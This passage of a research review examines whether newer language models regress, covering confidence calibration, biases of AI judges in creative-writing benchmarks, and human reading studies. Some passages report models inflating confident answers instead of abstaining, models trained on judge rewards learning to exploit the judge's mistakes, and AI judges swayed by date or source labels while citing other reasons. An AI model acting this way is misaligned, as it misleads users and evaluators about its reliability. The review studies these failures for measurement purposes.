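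In the same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported a much more favourable result. On medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with its own base model and plotted all four answer options, whereas the medical paper compared it with GPT-3.5 and plotted only the chosen option. The two findings are compatible, because GPT-4 could easily have been worse calibrated than its base model and better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

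OpenAI's plots also don't show which part of post-training caused the loss of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues investigated this in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, using agreement across samples as the measure of confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and the version trained to imitate good answers were reasonably calibrated, but the version that then went through preference training was not.

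They explain this by what each kind of training penalises. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, so ordinary training tends to remove the error. Imitation uses the same objective, but preference training and RLVR don't, so they have no built-in tendency to preserve calibration. This favours the reward reading over the strict one, since the theory allows such training to harm calibration but doesn't require it to. Further fine-tuning can also repair much of the harm. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that it cut one preference-trained model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.024.

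Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning breaks the pattern too, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when many samples gave a different answer. A high calibration error here partly reflects that the method is more accurate than its agreement rate suggests, and it would be odd to call that a loss of skill.

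### Bins, difficulty and missing answers

Errors within a bin can cancel out, which makes the ECE misleadingly low. Suppose a model gives 62% confidence to ten answers and gets nine right, then gives 68% to another ten and gets four right. With ten bins, all 20 answers fall between 60% and 70%, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, it is 0.28. Errors usually cancel less than this in real data. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating ECE, the gap between stated and token confidence changed by at most 0.027, about a tenth of the effect of changing the prompt context.

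Small samples also raise the score. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions, and its two lowest model ECEs are 0.067 and 0.069. The chance level is probably somewhat lower for models that are nearly certain of most answers, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the best models still mean little.

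Question difficulty matters much more. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science ones. To vary difficulty alone, they built LifeEval, which asks a model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true chance. Average confidence rose from 34.2% for the one-year range to 80.5% for the 20-year range, while the true chance rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

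A newer model can look worse calibrated just because its testers chose harder questions. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726 for Kimi K2, which got 23.3% of questions right. That corresponds to an average confidence of about 96%. A model with the same confidence could have an ECE of about 0.06 on a test where it got 90% right.

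Abstentions create a different problem, because testers often leave them out of the score. For example, an older model might answer 60 easy questions with 80% confidence, get 48 right and decline 40 hard ones. Its ECE would be zero. A newer model might do the same on the easy questions, but also answer the hard ones with 50% confidence and get ten right. Its ECE would be 0.10. The newer model gets a worse score, even though the two perform identically on every question they both answered, because its score includes the 40 questions that the older model declined.

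Testers handle this in different ways. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, so all models were compared on the same set, but this cut their logic test from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", some of which may have been the most honest in the sample. *ConfidenceBench* scores a refusal as a random guess among four options at 25% confidence. Refusing can still help an overconfident model, because a refusal adds an average of 0.1875 to the Brier score's total, while a wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81. Most refusals on questions about the wording of well-known books were about copyright, so they don't show whether the model knew the answer.

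### Better confidence, fewer refusals to guess

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning training improves the calibration of models' stated confidence. It compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models trained to imitate reasoning traces and models trained with reinforcement learning. Each model worked through a question, then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The tests included AIME mathematics, graduate-level science and two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA. On the factual tests, the ECE covers only attempted questions. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter models.

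| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Not attempted, both factual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.752 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, imitation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B, imitation then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 63 |

Calibration improved greatly in mathematics and also improved in science, where the ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.217 and then to 0.174. On the factual tests, the models almost stopped saying "I don't know", while accuracy barely changed. The imitation model was built from the Qwen base model rather than the instruction-tuned version, so the first two rows are not a strict before-and-after comparison. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked two reasoning models built from instruction-tuned ones, which also rarely abstained.

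Much of the improvement in mathematics calibration after reasoning training came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the models were overconfident throughout, these figures imply that average confidence was already about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and about 90% for the imitation model, while accuracy rose by 56 points.

Accuracy explains only part of the difference. On AIME, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.70 to 0.81 with imitation and to 0.93 in the reinforcement-learning model. On SimpleQA, it stayed at about 0.61 in all three models. A plausible reason is that working through a math problem produces evidence about the answer, such as a failed check, whereas thinking longer about an obscure person's birthday usually doesn't. On science questions, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower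 stated confidence, which fits this explanation.

The same training can also reduce abstention, because a pass-or-fail reward encourages the model to answer even when it can judge its own uncertainty well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports direct evidence that calibration does not ensure appropriate abstention. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' calibration stayed stable, but they still failed to abstain when they should have. Rewarding calibration in training is one possible remedy, although *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that even then, stated confidences tend to cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers.

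The factual results also depend on the model. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unattempted, against 480 for its instruction-tuned relative, DeepSeek-V3, but had a lower SimpleQA ECE (0.324 against 0.515). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise in answered questions "attempt inflation", and finds that R1 is still better calibrated on the questions both models attempted. R1 got 11.4% of the questions that only it attempted right, so those extra answers help a user only if a wrong answer does less than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good. R1's average confidence in them was roughly 49%, which at least indicates some doubt, while the 32-billion-parameter imitation model averaged about 75% confidence in its own extra answers and got under 4% right.

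LifeEval provides further evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than chat models. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Accuracy can't explain much of this difference, because the reasoning models averaged 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%. The chat group included some older and much smaller models, so reasoning training is unlikely to account for all of the gap.

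### Frontier models in 2026

*ConfidenceBench* compares several generations of commercial models on the same private questions, which cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model is very unlikely to know. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of 15 models three times and asked for a confidence percentage with every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
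|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

From Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the Brier score improved while the ECE got slightly worse, so a reader could report either progress or a small regression. The change from 4.5 to 4.6 is easier to interpret because the ECE halved while accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Opus's confidence matched its accuracy more closely and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

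Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, compared with 0.227 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Lite model belongs to a cheaper tier and is not a direct successor. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, but the last two scores are too close to separate.

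These results don't carry over to every kind of question. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found that all five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were overconfident in their forecasts. The gap between confidence and accuracy is much larger in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) reported a test on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, in which a frontier model first estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% every time. It was better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated in the fifties, so a mathematician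 could have used the ranking to decide which problems to try first while ignoring the percentages.

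## Creative work scored by AI judges

Many creative-writing benchmarks use an AI judge because creative quality, unlike calibration, has no ground truth, and having people read thousands of stories is slow and expensive. These judges have well-documented biases. When looking for a decline, the most important question is whether those biases affect the old and new models' scores equally.

### From prompt to rating

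EQ-Bench, a public project that tests the emotional and creative abilities of language models, runs a leaderboard called Creative Writing v3. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model responds three times to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 96 pieces. The prompts test areas such as humour, romance and spatial awareness. An AI judge scores the pieces against a rubric (a list of criteria, each with a scale) and also compares different models' pieces in pairs. The benchmark's run command specifies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

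The results of the comparisons go into Elo, a rating system that comes from chess. In its standard form, a model rated *R*_A should beat one rated *R*_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The rating describes only a model's standing among the others in the pool. To get a figure that fits the public leaderboard, a tester has to load the stored results of earlier models.

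Elo ratings and rubric scores are different quantities that are easy to confuse. LLM Stats lists Grok 4.1 Thinking, with an Elo rating of 1,721.9, in the same ranking as a Qwen model at 87.5%, which is evidently a rubric score. The difference between these two numbers is meaningless because they are on different scales.

### Order, length and labels

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something other than the quality it is supposed to measure. The usual test is to change only that thing and see whether the verdicts change.

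To control for order, the tester shows the judge each pair of stories twice, with the positions swapped. Suppose a new model's stories win 66% of the time when they come first and 46% when they come second. The average, 56%, is a better estimate of how often the judge favours the new model's writing than either figure alone. Coming first raises the win rate by about 10 points from that average, and coming second lowers it by the same amount.

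To test whether an AI judge favors length, the tester can pad a story without improving it and see whether the score rises. An easier check is to measure how closely scores correlate with length across many pieces, but a correlation can't prove bias by itself, because longer pieces may be better developed.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether source and date labels affect AI judges' choices. The researchers took 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, all written by people, and attached an arbitrary source or date to each text. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each pair, then swapped the labels and asked again.

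GPT-4o chose the first story 77% of the time when that story was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 61% of the time with the labels reversed. On answers to questions, the same swap moved its choices by 30 percentage points. Swapping the dates on stories moved Gemini's choices by only 4 points, but Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited that story to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap. These are net shifts, so the share of individual verdicts that changed could be larger.

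The judges also had to explain each choice, and none of their explanations mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency and similar qualities, so a tester can't rule out this bias by reading a judge's reasons. A tester who told GPT-4o which of two models was newer might well measure an improvement that didn't exist. Hiding names and dates from the judge easily prevents this.

Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the stories' labels but kept the stories in the same order. GPT-4o chose the first story about 70% of the time, averaged over both versions of the labels. That could be order bias, or the better stories may have happened to come first.

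### Preference for AI writing

A judge may also favour its own text or text that resembles it. This bias is harder to detect because a tester can't easily change a story's style without changing its quality, and a model that scores its own stories highest might have written the best ones. In 2024, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* included a ranking of judges with separate columns for bias towards a judge's own writing and towards its model family. To show that a judge overrates its own kind of writing, however, a tester needs an outside standard, usually ratings from people who read the same texts without knowing who wrote them.

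Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, made this comparison on 200 short stories, half from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and half from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In total, 115 people supplied 441 sets of ratings, about two per story, scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities one at a time. The source of each story was hidden from both the people and the judge. The table gives average ratings for four of the qualities.

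| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers saw little difference between the two sets of stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 measures, authenticity and elaboration, while the AI judge rated them significantly higher on all 11. The gap between the two sets on novelty was 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for the readers. On overall creativity, the judge's gap was nearly equal to the readers', but its scores were almost at the top of its scale, which left little room for a larger gap.

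That ceiling makes regressions hard to detect. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six of the qualities, including originality and creativity, so its scores on those six could not show any difference between models.

Llama wrote none of the stories, so it favored AI writing in general, not just its own. The readers' ratings have a weakness too. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories for anyone who chose to read in Italian. Many readers were therefore probably reading human plots in AI prose, which may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike. Llama's scores for the human stories hardly matched the readers', with a rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With only about two readers per story, even an excellent judge's correlation would have been well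 below 1.

Literature reviews produced a much larger reversal. They are factual, but a good one needs an original way of organising its field. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew and made about 3,000 judgements. They ranked the human drafts first, and AI drafts won 23% of the decisive matches against them. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human drafts eighth, behind seven of the nine AI systems.

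An AI judge can also favour human writing. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score 150 film plots written by people and 150 written by language models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02. Yet the paper reports that the judge was 51% accurate at telling creative plots from uncreative ones, which is close to guessing.

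Much of that failure comes from the cut-off, which counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all of them written by humans. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the judge would score a random human plot above a random AI plot about three times in four. People who compared 100 such pairs chose the human plot in 88, so the judge was weaker than people but still useful.

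The same paper's correlation of 0.159 between judge and human reviewers is for scores of how much machine-learning papers contribute to their field, not for scores of stories. The judge read only the introductions, while the reviewers had the whole paper. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.234, which is still weak. The result on repeatability is more worrying, because when Lu and colleagues had Claude assess 20 solutions to practical problems three times each, it reached the same verdict every time on only 40% of them.

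### How bias creates a false trend

Let *Q* be the quality of a model's writing by some chosen standard, such as the average rating from a large panel of readers. Let *B* be the judge's bias towards that model's writing. Apart from chance, the judge's average score is *Q* + *B*, so

measured change = (*Q*_new − *Q*_old) + (*B*_new − *B*_old).

The first bracket is the true change. The second is zero if the judge is equally biased towards both models, however large that bias is. A judge that overrates all AI writing by a full point can therefore still correctly measure the change from one model to the next.

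In the literature reviews, for example, the judge was badly wrong when comparing human drafts with AI drafts, but its published ratings put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did. Only two pairs of neighbours changed places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.97. The judge was a Qwen model, and in both pairs the system that moved up was also a Qwen model. The experts had rated the systems in each pair closely, so this may be chance, but a preference for similar text would also produce it.

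When the bias changes between models, it can reverse a trend. For example, if quality really declined by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, a judge from the same family as the newer model could still score the newer model higher.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large panel of readers | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Judge's bias | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Judge's score | 7.3 | 7.5 | +0.2 |

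The benchmark would show a small improvement, and adding more stories would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge resembled the old model instead, with the two biases swapped, the old model would score 7.9 and the new one 6.9, making a modest decline look severe.

A judge that scores every model generously is easy to mistake for one that favours its own work. In a test by the software company Tessl, which did not involve creative writing, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own work at 96.5, while GPT-5.5 scored the same work at 89.2. Tessl attributes the whole 7.3-point gap to the grading. But Opus also scored GPT-5.5's work higher than GPT-5.5 did, by 92.3 to 88.4, and generosity towards both models cancels out when they are compared. Opus put itself 4.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 put Opus 0.8 points ahead, so the choice of judge changes the comparison by 3.4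 points. GPT-5.5 scored its own work slightly lower than the other judges did, so a tester can't assume that every model favours itself.

The bias probably differs most between two models when they write very differently. This may partly explain why the AI judge used by Karouzos and colleagues so strongly preferred Olmo 3 Think's stories to its base model's. A base model's rougher text is much less like a judge's own output than a reasoning model's text is. Comparing two successive chat models from one company is safer, though a deliberate change of style between them could bring the problem back.

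### New judges and models trained on their verdicts

The equation assumes that the same judge scores both models. If a leaderboard scores the old model with one judge and the new model with that judge's successor, the result also includes any difference between the judges. A successor that is half a point stricter would make every later model seem to write worse. On Arena-Hard, the chat test that Yin and colleagues also used, switching judges lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and moved it from second place to eighth.

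To prevent this, testers can keep the old stories and have the new judge score everything again. That removes the difference in strictness between the two judges, but the new judge may still be more biased towards one model than another. A judge can also change while its name stays the same, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording the exact version of every model and keeping a sample that people have reviewed.

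A bias can grow even if the judge stays the same. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Justice or Prejudice* that developers also use AI judges to supply rewards in training. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including what the judge rewards by mistake. Training then raises *B*_new, and the judge's scores may keep improving after readers have stopped noticing any gain.

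Choosing between checkpoints has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a developer has eight checkpoints that write equally well, and the judge's bias towards them varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will beat the average by about 0.28 points, entirely because of the judge's bias. A fair test therefore needs a judge that the developer didn't use for training or selection, and outsiders usually can't confirm that.

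### Reducing the bias

Swapping the order is the easiest remedy, and it works well because the tester fully controls the order. If going first always adds the same advantage, averaging the results from the two orders removes it.

Controlling for length takes more care. A tester can set a narrow range in the prompt, as Tutone and colleagues did for their AI stories (200 to 500 words), or estimate statistically how often the new model would win if both stories were equally long. But if the new model's stories are worse because they have become thin and short, the statistical adjustment will hide part of the decline.

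Preference for similar text is the hardest of these biases to remove. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges score several dimensions in a structured way. In the worked example, if the entire 0.6-point difference in bias were self-preference, a reduction of that size would leave 0.41 points, still just enough to hide the 0.4-point decline.

Using several judges from unrelated companies can help, because averaging their scores dilutes any one judge's preference for its own model family. But averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the overall usefulness of a review about 75% of the time, but with the experts only 61% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time, so their verdicts were not just individual taste. The agreement between the two AI judges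 was therefore a misleading sign of accuracy.

The most direct remedy is to have people score a random sample of stories from both models, and to subtract the difference in bias that the sample reveals:

corrected change = judge's change on all stories − (estimated *B*_new − estimated *B*_old).

In the worked example, this is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, the true decline. The sample has to include the new model's stories. If people scored only the old model's stories, the tester would subtract the same 0.3 points from both scores and still report an improvement.

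The precision of the correction depends on how many stories are scored. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the readers' score varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With *n* stories from each model, the standard error of the estimated difference in bias is 1.5 × √(2/*n*). For 100 stories each, the standard error is 0.21 points, so a decline of 0.4 just misses the usual threshold for significance. For 400 each, it is 0.11, and the same decline is clearly significant. The readers also need to be careful. Surge AI, which runs a writing leaderboard with expert writers as judges, argues that people who vote after a few seconds also reward polish.

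Human verdicts can also improve the judge. Zhao and colleagues added earlier comparisons and the experts' votes on them to the judge's prompt, choosing examples similar to the case at hand, along with research gaps that experts had identified. For overall usefulness, the rank correlation between the Qwen judge's leaderboard and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.634. Stronger judges also improved, with GPT-5.4 rising from 0.770 to 0.952 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.809 to 0.976. However, the examples came from existing systems, and a future model with a different style could introduce a bias that they do not correct.

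*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI judges can be improved. Its method, CreaEval, uses two models. The first reads the response and writes down evidence for each criterion, and the second scores that evidence against the rubric without seeing the response. The main test used 200 responses to a six-step creative problem-solving task, which included identifying challenges in a future scenario and planning a solution. Two human raters had scored all the responses.

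The agreement measure is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. CreaEval averaged 0.64, and a model trained on human scores was second, at 0.47. A judge that scored the response directly reached 0.24, and asking it to reason step by step before scoring did not help (0.22). On a separate story-writing test, CreaEval reached 0.71, compared with 0.36 for direct scoring.

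Length bias improved much less, with the correlation between a plan's length and its development score falling by about 6% relative to direct scoring. Judges from four companies also gave more consistent scores under CreaEval, but in the main test all four used evidence extracted by a single model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Higher agreement with people also doesn't show that the remaining bias is equal for an old model and a new one, and Wang and colleagues did not test this. CreaEval may be poorly suited to testing the complaint that newer models sound robotic. The scoring model isn't given the prose, so it can penalise a flat voice only if the first model has noted it, and the story test's four criteria (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) don't include voice.

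## Human readers and measures of variety

A panel of people can check an AI judge's verdicts. But most panels only pick which of two short pieces they prefer, so they can miss that a model writes nearly the same piece every time.

### How a blind reading study works

A good study hides more from its readers than who wrote each text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), four readers judged 20 paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had rewritten in two ways. The researchers concealed the model, the prompts, their hypotheses and all earlier results. Each reader saw ten paragraphs in each version and never both versions of the same paragraph, because a reader who sees both may guess the purpose of the experiment. Readers also couldn't change an answer after submitting it, so later questions couldn't influence earlier answers.

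That design suits ratings, where a reader scores each text separately. Ratings can reveal that both texts are poor, but some readers may score more generously than others. A paired design avoids this problem by showing the reader two texts written from the same prompt, in random order, and asking which is better. However, a reader with no preference has to pick one anyway unless ties are allowed. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, considered using pairs to judge whether a line of dialogue was reasonable. They chose a yes-or-no rating instead, because people in a pilot struggled to rank two reasonable lines consistently. They also included random replies and reworded human replies as controls, and readers rated the random ones lowest and the reworded ones highest.

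Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with kappa, or with the closely related Krippendorff's alpha:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each choose the new model's story half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Agreement on 70% therefore gives a kappa of 0.4, and agreement on 54% gives 0.08. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for chance when there are more than two readers.

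### Experts and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of excerpts. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and in the style of a well-known author. One of the 28 writers wrote one excerpt in each pair, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the other. No writer judged their own work. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the author's complete works and repeated the comparison. Readers had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or used AI to write the explanations.

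| Which excerpt is better written? | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI excerpt, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Chose the AI excerpt, further-trained GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
| Kappa, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Kappa, further-trained GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Because these odds are inverses of each other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The experts' ratio of 0.13 therefore means that they chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one, though it is easy to misread as a preference of nearly eight to one.

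Majority votes also make a preference look stronger. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), three experts judged each pair, and the majority favoured human writing over the prompted models in 82.7% of cases. Three independent readers who each had a 73% chance of choosing the human excerpt would produce a majority for it about 82% of the time. An 82.7% majority rate and a 73% individual rate could therefore describe about the same strength of preference.

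Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also identifies a group of mostly lay readers who value accessible, linguistically rich prose. It uses differences between readers to explain why studies of AI fiction contradict each other.

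Results also depend on what readers are asked. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of ratings favoured the AI story over its human counterpart for enjoyment. Readers who understood kitsch in terms of fluency had an 80% chance of enjoying the AI story more even when they judged it kitschier. A model's stories could therefore become more enjoyable and more formulaic at the same time.

These results don't show whether newer models write worse, because the AI excerpts were compared with human writing, not an older model's. They do mean the answer could depend on who is on the panel. If a new model's prose were easier to follow but had less voice, general readers might report progress while experts reported a regression.

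### Successive models and the same readers

The study most needed to test the complaint about newer models would have the same readers compare successive models' responses to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. No such study seems to exist for the leading models of 2024 to 2026.

The closest study is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares an older and a newer model in each of two families. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of stories, written from 20 premises. They compared stories by GPT-5, set to two levels of reasoning effort, with stories by the older GPT-4o. They also compared stories by DeepSeek-R1 with stories by DeepSeek-V3, the model that its developer upgraded with reinforcement learning to make R1.

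| Newer model against older | Chose the newer model's story | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52.6–69.5% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55.9–72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 33.7–50.9% |

Readers modestly preferred GPT-5, which is evidence against the claim that fiction always gets worse as models improve at code and mathematics. R1 may have been a step back, but its interval just includes an even split. Readers found R1's stories less engaging than V3's, choosing them only 39.3% of the time, yet chose them 61.4% of the time for provoking emotion. (An AI judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs.)

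The study used only twenty premises and one story per model for each, so its results depend a lot on chance. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, 2025) found that the same model can answer the same prompt with anything from below-average to original ideas. Subasic and colleagues cover more model generations, with five people rating each reply from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other models. But the raters judged how closely a line of everyday dialogue matched a human-written one and whether it was reasonable, which doesn't establish which model writes better.

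### Agreement and sample size

The seven students hardly agreed with one another (alpha = 0.07). Some researchers would reject such data. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a creativity benchmark, generally leaves out measures with a kappa below 0.4. That cutoff makes sense when each story needs a reliable score, but it is too strict for comparing two models.

Suppose every reader has a 60% chance of preferring the new model's story, whichever pair they see. Two readers will agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), which is the agreement expected by chance for a 60–40 split, so kappa is zero. The preference is still real, and with enough readers we can measure it precisely. The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.08, but their 2,850 judgements of the prompted models' writing were enough to estimate that they preferred the AI writing between about 55% and 59%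 of the time.

Low agreement is also normal for this kind of task. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 opinions on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the readers split almost evenly across all the options. For *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied people who highlighted web articles for their own purposes. In a typical article of 70 sentences, two readers who each highlighted 14 had about four in common, compared with the 3.5 expected from sentence position and length alone.

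A small preference takes many readings to establish. If the true preference is *p*, the number of independent comparisons that gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70–30 | about 50 |
| 60–40 | about 190 |
| 55–45 | about 780 |

Each pairing in the student study received 140 votes, enough to reliably detect only preferences of about 62–38 or stronger. Even that assumes the votes are independent, and seven votes on one pair of stories provide less information than one vote on each of seven pairs. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of *r*, then *m* of them are equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent votes.

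This correction can change a conclusion. Across all 60 pairs, the students chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of 420 votes. If the votes were independent, that would be 2.1 standard errors from an even split, just past the usual threshold for significance. With the alpha of 0.07 as the correlation, the 420 votes are equivalent to about 296 independent votes, and the gap shrinks to 1.8 standard errors, below that threshold. Low agreement kept the effective number of votes higher, since a correlation of 0.4 would have reduced it to about 124.

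Individual readers also have consistent preferences. One student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%, so a different group of seven might have produced a different average. More readers would fix that but wouldn't make up for too few texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. With that many readers, chance error from who took part is tiny, but other passages might have given a different result.

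### Variety across many answers

All these comparisons show a reader one piece from each model at a time. If an old model writes 100 different mediocre stories from one prompt, and a new model writes the same very good story 100 times, the new model will win every paired comparison but bore anyone who reads all 100 of its stories. A reading study and a variety study can therefore disagree without either being wrong, as the two measures of Olmo 3 Think's stories did. Such repetition may account for part of the complaint that newer models sound robotic, because regular users read many outputs from the same model.

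The simplest measures of variety count words, for example by dividing the number of different words by the total. Rewording can raise these measures without changing the content, since "the sea was calm" and "the ocean lay still" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "the". Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a score based on phrases that do not appear on the web. The score was clearly higher for human film plots than for AI ones (0.72 against 0.53), but almost the same for unconventional and ordinary solutions to practical problems (0.76 against 0.75).

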